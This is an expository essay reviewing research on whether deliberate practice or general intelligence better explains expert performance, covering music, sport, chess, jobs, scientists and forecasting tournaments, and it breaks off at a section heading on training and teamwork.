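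Platz and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of deliberate practice on musical achievement*, combined 13 studies of 788 musicians and found a correlation of 0.61, or 37% of the variance. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014) pointed out in their reply, *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, that this figure already includes a correction for measurement error. The disagreement was therefore between 30% and 37%, and either figure leaves most of the variance in musical skill unexplained by practice. In their 2020 critique, Hambrick and colleagues appear to have corrected the 0.61 a second time, so the resulting shares for music, which go up to 100%, are best ignored.

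The broadest meta-analysis is by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*. They screened 9,331 records and kept 88 studies, with 157 correlations between practice and performance and 11,135 participants. They later published a correction, and Hambrick and colleagues give the revised shares:

| Field | Correlations | Participants | Variance explained by practice |
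|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 11,135 | 14% |

The figure for professions matters most for deciding whether chess and music are special cases, but it has the least evidence behind it. In the original article, the average correlation for professions was 0.05, and the reported *p*-value implies that the true average could plausibly lie between about −0.15 and 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.25 would mean that practice explains only 6% of the variance, so a gap between professions and games is likely, but its size is uncertain.

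Ordinary work may also teach more than Ericsson allowed. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study of insurance salespeople in which sales performance correlated at 0.13 with accumulated deliberate practice and at 0.37 with the number of cases a person handled. Successful salespeople may attract more cases, so the higher correlation does not prove that they learned on the job. But the study does not support the idea that deliberate practice is the best predictor of performance in every occupation.

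### Practice in less predictable activities

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald also grouped the activities by predictability, which they defined by how much a situation can change while someone plans and acts, and by how many actions are possible. They expected practice to be more closely related to performance in predictable activities, and found that it was.

| Predictability | Example | Correlation with practice | Variance explained |
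|---|---|---|---|
| High | Running | 0.49 | 24% |
| Moderate | Fencing | 0.35 | 12% |
| Low | Handling an aviation emergency | 0.21 | 4% |

These figures come from the original article. The later correction changed the shares for individual fields by only a percentage point or two, so a sixfold difference probably remains.

Performance in unpredictable activities may be harder to measure, which would lower its correlation with practice. Measurement error would have to be severe to account for the whole gap, however. If the reliabilities of the practice and performance measures were 0.8 and 0.9 in predictable activities, both would have to be about 0.36 in unpredictable ones for the true correlations to be equal. Reliability can be that low: Ericsson and Harwell cite a value of 0.36 for triathlon results within a season. But both measures would have to be that poor across a whole group of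 studies, so error probably explains only part of the gap.

Researchers may also have counted hours of the wrong activity. Ericsson complained that one of the 88 studies, on decisions in aviation crises, counted flying aeroplanes as practice. A pilot can fly for years without an engine fire, and those hours give little practice at dealing with one. The correlation may therefore be low because people rarely practise for emergencies, rather than because practice would help them little.

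An activity can also be unpredictable without being open-ended. A fencer has to react to an opponent's sudden moves, but the aim never changes and the score shows who won. The head of a company may have months to make a decision and still not know what the problem is. In both fencing and company strategy, new situations match old ones only loosely, so the gradient is a reason to expect hours of practice to explain less in open-ended work. But applying it to management means extrapolating from activities like fencing to a different kind of difficulty.

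### Which studies belong in the average

Ericsson and Harwell argue that the 2014 average is low because Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald counted almost any organised activity as practice. A study of nursing education measured hours spent at lectures and seminars. For one group of athletes, the total included time spent watching their sport on television. State-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much as international athletes, who had received eight times as much individual coaching. Adding those hours together hides the difference that Ericsson's theory predicts.

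For their own analysis, Ericsson and Harwell kept a study only if it measured consistently superior performance and counted practice that was designed to improve that performance and was either solitary or individually supervised. They kept 14 of the 157 correlations. The average correlation rose to 0.54, which accounts for 29% of the variance, about twice the revised figure for all 88 studies.

They then corrected for measurement error, which makes a modest difference in some cases and a very large one in others. The original 2014 average was a correlation of 0.35. With reliabilities of 0.8 for practice and 0.9 for performance, it becomes

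0.35 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.41

and the variance explained rises from 12% to 17%. Ericsson and Harwell assumed reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, so their correlation becomes

0.54 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78

and the variance explained rises from 29% to 61%. They chose 0.6 because people remember distant years badly. In one study athletes estimated their practice on two occasions, and the answers agreed well only for the most recent five years. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, or higher. With 0.8 for both measures, the 61% falls to 46%, or less than half.

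Hambrick and colleagues mainly object that Ericsson kept changing the standard for including studies. In his first response to the meta-analysis, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including his own work on darts and spelling bees, which he had used elsewhere to argue for deliberate practice. He wrote that most of them had no record of a teacher supervising all or most of the practice. In 2019 he and Harwell required only that a study describe individual sessions with a teacher or coach. Under this looser rule, they classed eight correlations as deliberate practice, seven of them from studies he had rejected.

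Miller and colleagues tried to settle the matter by having raters classify the practice in each study from its methods section. They found correlations of 0.40 for deliberate practice and 0.21 for other practice. Hambrick and colleagues reply that the raters broke their own rule, for example by accepting a chess study whose methods section never mentions deliberate practice.

The critics are right that the standard changed, and Ericsson and Harwell are right that lectures and television do not belong in a test of the theory. But the narrower selection supports Ericsson's side less than it seems to. In the 14 correlations, practice with a teacher predicted performance only slightly better than practice without one, at 0.56 and 0.51, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the correlations come from games, music and sport and one from a spelling bee, so the 61% is not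 evidence about professional work.

### Chosen and remembered hours

The correction for measurement error accounts for random mistakes but not bias. If successful musicians overestimate their childhood practice because they believe it made them successful, the measured correlation between practice and success is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found a pattern that fits this worry. In the original article, practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, 12% when they used questionnaires and 5% when someone logged the practice as it happened. But no one has logged the practice of aspiring experts throughout their development, and a log of recent weeks or months may miss the years that mattered. The studies also covered different activities. The pattern is a good reason to distrust recalled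 hours, but we can't tell from it how much recall inflates the correlations.

People also choose how much to practise. The psychologist Robert Sternberg suggested in 1996 that hours of practice may partly reflect ability, because people give up what they do badly. A large twin study by Miriam Mosing, Fredrik Ullén and their colleagues supports the idea that inherited traits affect this choice. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half the variation in how much people had practised music. Ericsson could accept that result, since the 1993 article already allowed that inherited differences might affect motivation and the capacity for hard work. But it means researchers cannot treat hours of practice as a purely environmental cause and attribute only the remaining differences in performance to talent.

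Total hours are a crude measure of training. Ralf Krampe and Ericsson compared young expert pianists with others aged 52 to 68. The older pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and the younger ones for 17,927, yet the older group played no better. Much of their later practice had only maintained their skill, and hours from the last ten years predicted performance better than the lifetime total. Lifetime hours would have left a great deal of the variance in performance unexplained, much of it due to practice. The 86% of variance that hours leave unexplained across the 88 studies therefore includes some effects of practice and does not measure how much intelligence matters.

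### How world-class performers trained

Ericsson and colleagues claimed in 1993 that differences in practice help explain differences in performance even at elite level. In *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) tested this claim on athletes. Practice explained about 20% of the variance in performance across all skill levels, but only 1% among athletes who competed nationally or internationally.

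Ericsson (2016) objected that they had left out two results that favoured his view. In both, hours of individual training with a coach correlated strongly with the level athletes had reached (0.87 and 0.92). Ericsson and Harwell later added that range restriction would produce the 1% figure, since elite athletes differ little from one another.

An accidental duplication in the 2014 meta-analysis shows how strong that effect can be. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald included essentially the same data on a group of pianists twice, from two articles. The correlation was the second highest of the 157 when experts and amateurs were analysed together, but the correlations for the two groups separately ranked 130th and 155th. Range restriction may therefore explain much of the drop among elite athletes. It doesn't justify the 1993 claim, which was specifically about differences among elite performers.

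Range restriction cannot explain why the very best sometimes have fewer hours of practice. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study by the sports scientist Arne Güllich, who compared 83 Olympic or world championship medallists with 83 similar international athletes who had no such medals. By age 18, the medallists had trained 948 fewer hours in their main sport. They had also started it about a year and a half later and had more experience of other sports.

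Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, looked for the same pattern outside sport. Their review in *Science*, which Hambrick and Macnamara co-wrote, draws on 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including athletes, chess players, composers and Nobel laureates, and on 66 studies of young and less advanced performers. It found that outstanding children and outstanding adults were largely different people. Among the young and less advanced performers, those who practised more in their discipline generally performed better later. But world-class adults had practised more in other disciplines than people just below their level, and had improved more gradually in their early years.

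The review adds evidence about scientists, whose work is open-ended, to a literature built mostly on games, music and sport. But the news site Silicon Canals points out that the 34,839 people were not a single group followed from childhood, and that success was defined differently in each field, such as by medals, rankings, citations or awards. A Nobel Prize also depends on a committee's judgement, unlike a race time.

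Experience in several disciplines might help because skills transfer between them, which would count against Ericsson's view that training is always specific. Hambrick and colleagues offer two other explanations for the athletes. Starting late may prevent injury and burnout, and trying several sports makes a child more likely to find one that suits them. A swimmer who discovers at 14 that she is built for rowing has benefited from trying both, even if swimming taught her nothing about rowing.

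In *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), the economics blog Marginal Revolution asks whether the review is "conditioning on a collider". The post points out that short players do well in professional basketball because only exceptionally skilled short players get in. The same could happen with practice. Suppose an academy admits violinists at 14 if they score 100 on a test. Jon gains 20 points per 1,000 hours of practice, so he needs 5,000 hours to get in. Mara gains 40 points per 1,000 hours and needs 2,500. Each then practises for another 5,000 hours, which takes Jon to 200 and Mara to 300. Mara is now the better player with fewer total hours, 7,500 to Jon's 10,000, even though every hour of practice helped them both.

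This kind of selection could also explain why the best violinists in Cleveland had not practised more than the good ones. It does not explain why future world-class performers improve more slowly when they are young, because Mara and Jon were at the same level at 14. Mara might learn faster because of higher general intelligence (g), a better ear or a better teacher, and a researcher who had recorded only her hours could not tell which.

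## Studies that measure intelligence and later performance

To find out whether someone like Mara learns faster because of her general intelligence (g), a researcher has to test her abilities and count her hours of practice. This is easiest in a laboratory, where everyone can start as a beginner and get the same amount of it.

### Learning a new task in the laboratory

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed in 1988 that different abilities matter at different stages of learning. *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989) describes the model and the experiments behind it.

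A new cashier has to key in a code for each kind of fruit. At first she needs to understand the system and look up the codes, and how well she does depends largely on g. After a few days she knows what to do and is getting quicker. Perceptual speed now matters most. This is how fast a person can compare simple symbols, as in a test of crossing out every letter "a" on a page. Eventually she enters the codes without thinking, and the remaining differences between cashiers come mainly from how fast their fingers move.

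The sequence depends on the codes staying the same. If the shop changed them every morning, the cashier would have to keep thinking about them, and g would continue to affect performance. Ackerman predicted that on a task with no consistent parts, practice would not weaken the link between g and performance.

In one of Ackerman's experiments, 65 students at the University of Minnesota directed planes at a simulated airport. A plane joined the queue every seven seconds, and the student had to bring it into a holding pattern, move it down through three levels and land it on one of four runways. Six rules governed the moves. For instance, a jumbo jet could never use a short runway, and some other planes could use one only in certain weather. The weather changed about twice a minute. The students also took 22 ability tests. They practised the task for three hours in all, and Ackerman measured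 how long they took to respond when the wind changed.

The participants' average response time fell from 16.2 seconds to 5.1, and the standard deviation fell from 9.2 seconds to 2.1. Reasoning ability correlated moderately with performance at the start, but less so with practice. The correlation with perceptual speed rose and then fell, while the correlation with simple reaction time rose. In a later experiment, 86 students practised the same task for four hours, and g again mattered most at the beginning.

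The shrinking standard deviation of response times matters as much as the falling correlation. If the correlation between reasoning and response time had stayed at 0.4 throughout, a student one standard deviation above average in reasoning would have been about 3.7 seconds faster than the average student at the start (0.4 × 9.2), but only 0.8 seconds faster at the end (0.4 × 2.1). The practical advantage of better reasoning can therefore become much smaller even if the correlation stays the same.

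The weather in the simulation changed, but the rules did not, so the task was consistent in Ackerman's sense. Real air traffic control is less consistent. In a later article, *Nonsense, common sense, and science of expert performance* (Ackerman, 2013), he cites it as a job that keeps presenting new situations, and reports that intellectual abilities are strongly related to performance among both novices and experienced people. Another training study, *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition*, found that the link between cognitive ability and performance on a complex task grew stronger over the training sessions.

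These results suggest that g should keep mattering in open-ended work, where new problems keep arising. But Ackerman developed the model for skills that depend on movement, such as operating machinery, and explicitly excluded chess and physics problems. His students also practised for hours, while the disputes about expertise concern people who have practised for years.

### Chess and Go

Chess has fixed rules, but most games soon reach a position that neither player has seen before, so it is hard to tell from Ackerman's model alone whether a strong player's g should stop mattering.

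Individual studies of IQ and chess rating have produced different results. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviews them along with similar research on other skills. Two studies, with 25 and 26 players, found correlations near zero. A third, by Roland Grabner and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.35 among 90 players, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.52.

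A 2016 meta-analysis of 19 chess studies by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and chess skill, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in skill. Practice explained 24% in the studies of games described earlier. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles without relying on acquired knowledge, correlated with skill at 0.33 among unranked players and at only 0.10 among ranked ones.

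This fits Ericsson's view that intelligence matters to beginners and matters less as they acquire expertise, but age or the way skill was measured could also explain it. Nearly all the unranked players were children or teenagers, and nearly all the ranked players were adults. The researchers also used chess tests to measure the unranked players' skill and official ratings for the ranked players. Intelligence could matter more in childhood, or be more closely related to chess test scores than to ratings, regardless of expertise. Range restriction may also play a part. Another meta-analysis found that chess players score higher on cognitive tests than people who don't play, and one possible reason is that less able players lose more often and give up.

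Following the same players over time avoids comparing children with adults. Nemanja Vaci and colleagues did this in 2019, using tournament players' career records. They found that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak and lost less of their skill in old age. This resembles the invented example of Cleo and Dev, whose higher g doubled what they learned per hour. However, Vaci and colleagues measured practice by the number of tournament games played, which Ericsson classed as competition. If the more intelligent players also studied more between tournaments, part of their apparent advantage in learning would come from extra practice.

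A study of 263 Go players suggests another reason why chess results vary. Hiromi Masunaga and John Horn asked the players to choose moves in unfamiliar positions. Fluid intelligence correlated with the quality of their choices at 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals. The differences between these correlations could be due to chance. Yet within the same groups, fluid intelligence had almost no relation to the players' official rank.

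Hambrick and colleagues suggest that a skilled player can steer a real game towards familiar positions, which the test did not allow. If so, intelligence still helped experts with new problems, but their knowledge of the game let them avoid many such problems in real games. The head of a company has much less power to steer a market towards familiar conditions, so success at Go tournaments may be a poor guide to what intelligence contributes to running a company.

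### Pianists and the circumvention hypothesis

Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick tested 57 pianists on sight-reading, or playing a piece from the score without having rehearsed it. Deliberate practice explained 45% of the variance in how well they played. Working memory capacity, which was almost unrelated to how much the pianists had practised, explained a further 7.4%.

If the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis were true, working memory should have helped the least practised pianists most. Meinz and Hambrick found that it appeared to help equally at every level of practice. But with a sample of 57, they had little chance of detecting such a difference, so their study is stronger evidence that working memory mattered on average than that it mattered equally to everyone.

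Small samples can also cause a study to miss a real correlation. Reinhard Kopiez and Ji In Lee tested 52 students majoring in piano and found a correlation of 0.26 between working memory and sight-reading, which was not statistically significant. The 7.4% share in Meinz and Hambrick's study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. The two studies got practically the same result, even though only Meinz and Hambrick's was statistically significant.

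Hambrick and colleagues collected 15 studies that could show whether expertise reduces the effect of ability. They classed three as showing a reduction, ten as showing none and two as mixed or unclear. Most of the ten negative studies were too small to provide strong evidence, so the count is less damaging to the circumvention hypothesis than it seems. In one, a test of spatial ability correlated with skill at keyhole surgery at 0.39 among less experienced surgeons and 0.02 among more experienced ones. Hambrick and colleagues classed this study as showing no reduction because the difference was not quite significant, with fewer than 50 surgeons in each group.

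A researcher needs about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.33 to 0.10, the drop seen in the chess data. Of the 15 studies, only the chess meta-analysis had that many, and it is the one that confounds skill with age. Hambrick and colleagues rightly conclude that not much can be made of these results. The same caution applies to Ericsson's claim that intelligence stops mattering among experts.

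One of the three positive studies used a task less like chess. Sixty-seven people with different amounts of geological knowledge examined an area and mapped its bedrock. Most of the bedrock was hidden, so they had to infer its structure from exposed rocks and other visible features. Spatial ability helped those who knew little geology, but not those who knew a lot. Specialised knowledge can therefore replace a general ability even in a task that requires a good deal of inference, provided that the knowledge applies to new cases. Geological knowledge applies to unfamiliar areas because the rocks there follow the same physical laws.

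### Jobs of different complexity

Personnel psychologists have much larger samples, because employers have used mental tests to choose workers for a century. In 1984 John and Ronda Hunter analysed data from 515 studies of a test battery developed by the US Employment Service. They sorted the jobs by complexity and estimated how well general ability predicted performance at each level. After corrections, the correlation was 0.23 for the simplest jobs, such as feeding materials into a machine, and 0.58 for some of the most complex. In *Why g Matters* (1997), the sociologist Linda Gottfredson used such results to argue that g is above all an ability to deal with complexity, at work and in everyday life.

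This is the most direct evidence that intelligence matters more as work becomes less routine. But complex jobs are not necessarily open-ended. An electronics technician may need to understand a complicated circuit, yet the problem is clear and a successful repair is easy to recognise. The Hunters' pattern could therefore arise simply because complex jobs are harder to learn, and not because workers have to figure out what the problem is.

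The figures also depend on corrections for range restriction, which arises because employers tend to hire the more able applicants. Researchers need to know how much this narrows the range of scores before they can estimate what the correlation would be in an unselected group.

Suppose that the observed correlation, *r*, is 0.14 and that the employees' scores have two-thirds of the standard deviation found in the whole population. The population's standard deviation is then 1.5 times the employees', a ratio called *u*. The usual formula is

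corrected *r* = (*r* × *u*) ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

which here gives

(0.14 × 1.5) ÷ √(1 − 0.0196 + 0.0441) ≈ 0.21

The variance explained rises from 2% to a little over 4%. The formula assumes that an extra point on the test goes with the same gain in performance everywhere on the scale. The whole population contains more people with very high and very low scores, so ability accounts for more of the differences in performance.

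The calculation also assumes that employers selected applicants directly on their test scores. If employers used a mixture of school grades, interviews and experience, the calculation requires further information that researchers often lack. Sometimes nobody knows how widely the original applicants' scores varied, so researchers have to borrow a value of *u* from other studies.

### The revision of the job figures

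Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that personnel psychologists had applied these values too freely. In many studies, employers had tested existing employees and had not used the test to hire them. Sackett and colleagues argued that scores in such samples usually span a range not much narrower than among applicants, so a large correction is unjustified. They lowered the best-known overall estimate for cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Sackett and another group of colleagues later put the figure at 0.22 in a meta-analysis of studies from this century.

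Other personnel psychologists, In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, disagreed in 2023, arguing that current employees can also be a narrow group. An employer who never used the test may still have hired people for their education, which is related to test scores, and dismissed those who could not learn the job. Leaving out the correction means assuming that none of this narrowed the range of scores.

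Both sides have a point, because the right correction depends on what happened in each workplace. Where nobody recorded that, the observed correlation is probably too low and the corrected one is partly guesswork. The difference between the two is large enough to affect any comparison with chess. If supervisor ratings have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for it raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.32. If the range of scores is also two-thirds as wide as the population's, a further correction raises the correlation to 0.46. For the same data, the variance explained goes from 6% to 10% and then to 21%.

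A smaller correction would lower the Hunters' figures but not necessarily remove the difference between simple and complex jobs. If the range of scores in every kind of job was two-thirds as wide as in the population, undoing the correction reduces the figure for complex jobs from 0.58 to about 0.43 and the figure for simple jobs from 0.23 to about 0.16. The difference would shrink much further only if employers had narrowed the range more in simple jobs than in complex ones, which seems unlikely because demanding jobs usually have stricter entry requirements.

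Another weakness is that most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor may overrate an articulate employee, or have little idea who is doing good work. The psychologists Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and colleagues compared ratings with a better measure, performance on samples of the work, among 1,474 soldiers, including cooks and armour repairmen. During the first five years in the job, scores on the armed forces' entrance test had correlations of 0.38 to 0.42 with work-sample performance, but 0.18 to 0.36 with supervisors' ratings. In these jobs, ratings understated how much ability mattered. We don't know whether the same is true of senior managers, because nobody has a comparable work sample for running a company.

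### Intelligence after years of experience

If intelligence matters only while people learn a job, it should stop predicting performance once they have done it for some years. Hambrick and colleagues tested this by reanalysing data on 10,088 members of the US armed forces in 31 jobs. The military had given each of them a hands-on test of their work, which is a more trustworthy measure than supervisors' opinions.

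| Time in the job | People | Correlation between entrance test and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

The correlation drops after the first year and then stays about the same. An earlier analysis of data from the same military project found a similar pattern in average performance. The highest-scoring recruits were about 10 points ahead of the lowest-scoring ones on the hands-on test in the first year, and about 5 or 6 points ahead later. After more than three years, the lowest-scoring group had still not reached the highest-scoring group's starting level.

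In these results, something like Ackerman's first phase seems to end within a year or so, and experience then closes about half the gap. The other half persists for at least a few years, which contradicts the strong form of the circumvention hypothesis. In civilian data, general ability still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among workers with more than ten years' experience.

However, the people with long experience are a different group from the recruits, because some of the worst performers have left and some of the best have been promoted or found other work. Either kind of departure would narrow the range of ability in the group and could hide a larger effect of ability. Years in a job are also a poor measure of deliberate practice, as Krampe and Ericsson's study of ageing pianists showed. For example, a repairman may have spent three years doing the same easy repairs.

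The military jobs also weaken the case for a special link between intelligence and open-ended work. Repairing a vehicle and cooking for a camp are fairly well-defined tasks, yet ability continued to matter in them. This may be because even such jobs contain some new problems, as Ackerman's model implies. Farrell and McDaniel tested the model on civilian jobs in 2001. When they treated simple jobs as consistent, the effect of intelligence declined with experience, as the model predicts, but when they instead treated jobs that require a high tolerance for repetition as consistent, the effect rose slightly. Support for the model outside the laboratory therefore depends on how researchers decide which jobs are consistent.

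A correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variance, but it can still be useful to an employer. Suppose that 20% of applicants would succeed in a job, so an employer who hires one applicant in ten at random can expect 20% of those hired to succeed. According to standard tables that Hambrick and colleagues reproduce, hiring the top tenth on a test with a correlation of 0.20 raises this to 31%. Most of the people hired would still not succeed.

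### Scientists and gifted children

Research is more open-ended than most of the jobs in these studies. Early studies of scientists found little connection between intelligence and success. Among 224 biochemists, IQ correlated at −0.05 with how often other scientists had cited their work. Among 6,300 people with doctorates, ability in high school correlated with citations at 0.04 to 0.10.

These samples are extreme cases of range restriction, since almost nobody with low ability earns a doctorate in biochemistry. Ackerman compares such studies to testing whether the number of legs a person has affects swimming by looking only at elite swimmers. The correlation would be close to zero because nearly all of them have two legs. The same problem affects Ericsson's memory experiments, which trained university students. Ackerman points out that nobody has trained people with intellectual disabilities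 to the same level of memory, apart from rare cases of savants, whose feats are not the result of practice.

A larger body of evidence comes from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test that many American universities have used to select graduate students. Its general part measures broad reasoning skills, and its subject part measures knowledge of a field. In 2001, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined data from 1,753 samples.

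| Outcome | General test | Subject test |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the student's publications | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Research productivity | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The general test had a correlation of 0.24 with first-year grades, higher than its correlation with either research outcome. After correction for range restriction and measurement error, the correlations were 0.36 for grades, 0.20 for citations and 0.10 for research productivity. If intelligence became more important as problems became less defined, the test should predict research outcomes better than grades. But citations and publication counts are poor measures of good research and depend on luck, fashion and the size of the field, so the lower correlations may reflect flaws in these measures more than the role of intelligence.

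The subject test's better results don't show that general ability is unimportant either, because intelligent people tend to learn more. Among soldiers, entrance test scores correlated at 0.46 with job knowledge. A high physics score may partly reflect general ability that helped the student learn physics.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoids some of these problems by starting in childhood. Researchers gave the SAT, a test meant for college applicants, to children aged 13 or younger and followed more than 2,300 who scored in the top 1%. David Lubinski reported in 2009 that those at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to have published in a scientific or technical journal, and about three times as likely to hold a patent. Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found in 2005 that score differences within the top 1% also predicted who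 would earn a doctorate and who would get tenure at a leading American university.

These findings contradict the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold. All the children were far above any threshold usually suggested, and the differences between them still predicted success twenty years later. However, even when the higher group is three times as likely to achieve an outcome, most of its members may not achieve it. For example, if 5% of the lower group held a patent, 15% of the higher group would.

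The study can't separate ability from the opportunities that high scores bring. A child who does extraordinarily well on the SAT may skip a grade, enter a famous university and work with an eminent scientist, all of which make a patent or a tenured post more likely. The child may also enjoy mathematics and spend much more time on it. Test scores at 13 could predict how much people later practice as well as their ability to learn from it. The published comparisons do not include each group's hours of practice.

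Ericsson's supporters have often cited an older study of gifted children, in which the psychologist Lewis Terman recruited more than 1,000 with an IQ above 140. He missed two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes. Ackerman replies that exceptional achievers are so rare that even a good test will either miss most of them or select many more children who won't become exceptional. If 100 of 10,000 children will become elite performers, and a test classifies 70% of both groups correctly, it will select 70 of the future elite and 2,970 of the other 9,900 children. Only 2.3% of those selected (70 of 3,040) will reach the top. Terman's failure to select two future Nobel laureates is therefore no evidence that intelligence didn't matter to their work.

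### Does intelligence predict more in open-ended fields?

Observed correlations give the fairest starting point for a comparison, since researchers have corrected some fields' figures and not others'.

| Field | Measure of performance | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, all levels | Ratings or chess tests | 0.22 |
| Chess, ranked players | Ratings | 0.10 |
| Go | Moves in unfamiliar positions | 0.27 |
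| Military jobs, after the first year | Hands-on tests | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Civilian jobs, over ten years' experience | Supervisors' ratings | 0.20 |
| Science | Citations | 0.15 |

The correlations are not clearly higher in the more open-ended fields. Intelligence seems to explain about 5% of the variance in chess skill, 4% in experienced workers' performance and 2% in scientists' citations. The true figure for science could well be higher than the one for chess, because scientists are a more selected group than chess players and citations measure performance less accurately than chess ratings do. But nobody can correct for these differences with confidence.

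In the studies of practice described earlier, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in games and 1% in professions. The share explained by intelligence is roughly the same in both. Intelligence may therefore matter more than practice in professional work, even though it matters no more there than in chess. This pattern would be expected if intelligence partly compensates for weak feedback, as the theories of expertise allow. If poor feedback prevented anyone from becoming skilled, the correlation with intelligence should have fallen as well.

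This comparison is weak because it combines different people, tests and measures of success. The 1% for professions rests on only seven correlations, and that analysis covers different jobs from the studies of intelligence. Where researchers have measured both kinds of factor in the same people, knowledge and experience specific to the field have generally explained more than general ability. The military data are an exception, since the entrance test accounted for 4.4% of the variance in performance and time in the job for 2.8%. But Ericsson would have expected time in the job, unlike practice designed to improve performance, to predict little.

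Credentials make the comparison even harder. To become a surgeon or a research scientist, a person usually has to pass a long series of exams that favour people with high g, whereas anyone can join a chess club. In the professions, then, intelligence may have its largest effect on who gets in, and studies of people who are already in will miss that effect. But some of it may come from the exams themselves, which can select for more intelligence than the work requires.

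A convincing test would measure intelligence and practice in the same people before any employer or university had selected them, then track their performance on open-ended problems with an objective score. None of the chess, music or workplace studies does all of this. The workplace studies come closest on sample size, and they are good evidence against the irrelevance claim because ability still predicted performance after years in the job. They don't show whether ability matters most where problems are new and success is hard to judge, because researchers studying those jobs have had to rely on ratings, citations and other doubtful measures. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by scoring people's predictions against what later happens.

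## Forecasting tournaments as a test of open-ended reasoning

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to possible future events, such as whether North Korea will test a nuclear device by April, whether Moody's will downgrade Greek debt or who will win an election in Taiwan. Nobody can spend years practising every subject, and knowing Taiwanese politics is little help with Greek debt. If the same people do well on both, the reason must be something fairly general, such as intelligence, a method that works across subjects or a willingness to read a lot. Researchers can try to find out which, because forecasts can eventually be scored against what happened instead of relying on a supervisor's opinion.

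Tournament questions are only partly open-ended. The organisers choose them, set the deadlines and define what counts as a yes. A forecaster still has to work out which facts matter and how much weight to give them, but a manager whose sales are falling also has to work out which questions to ask.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for an outcome that occurred and 0 for one that did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, and therefore a 20% chance of not happening, and it happens, the score is

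(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. A forecast of 80% scores 1.28 if the event does not happen.

The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32 by saying so. Claiming to be certain would score 0 four times out of five and 2 otherwise, for a worse average of 0.40.

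Studies of AI forecasters, such as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), usually count only the squared error on "yes". This halves the score on a yes-or-no question, so the 80% forecast above would score 0.04.

### From Tetlock's experts to the Good Judgment Project

Kahneman and Klein used Philip Tetlock's study of political experts as an example of a task with almost no validity. Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) reports that 284 pundits made 82,000 predictions for the study between 1983 and 2003. They forecast up to five years ahead on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence or a coup would remove Gorbachev. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance.

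In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament between five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won in each of the first two years. It recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and gave them 199 questions that IARPA had chosen. In a sample of 743 regular participants, the average score was 0.30 (lower is better), compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible outcome an equal chance.

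This result is compatible with Tetlock's earlier one. The new questions stayed open for a little over three months on average, and the volunteers saw their scores whenever a question closed. Events a few months away probably depend more on what a careful reader can already see, and the volunteers had many more chances to learn from their mistakes than an expert who waits five years for an answer.

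The differences between forecasters were too consistent to be mostly luck. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The gap between the groups lasted for the rest of the two years. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for much of the variation. Psychologists infer general intelligence (g) from the same kind of pattern in mental tests, but here the common factor could also be diligence or a good method.

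Even good forecasters could not foresee some events. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the months passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, about what a steady 15% forecast would have scored, and did slightly worse than untrained people working alone.

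### Training and teamwork

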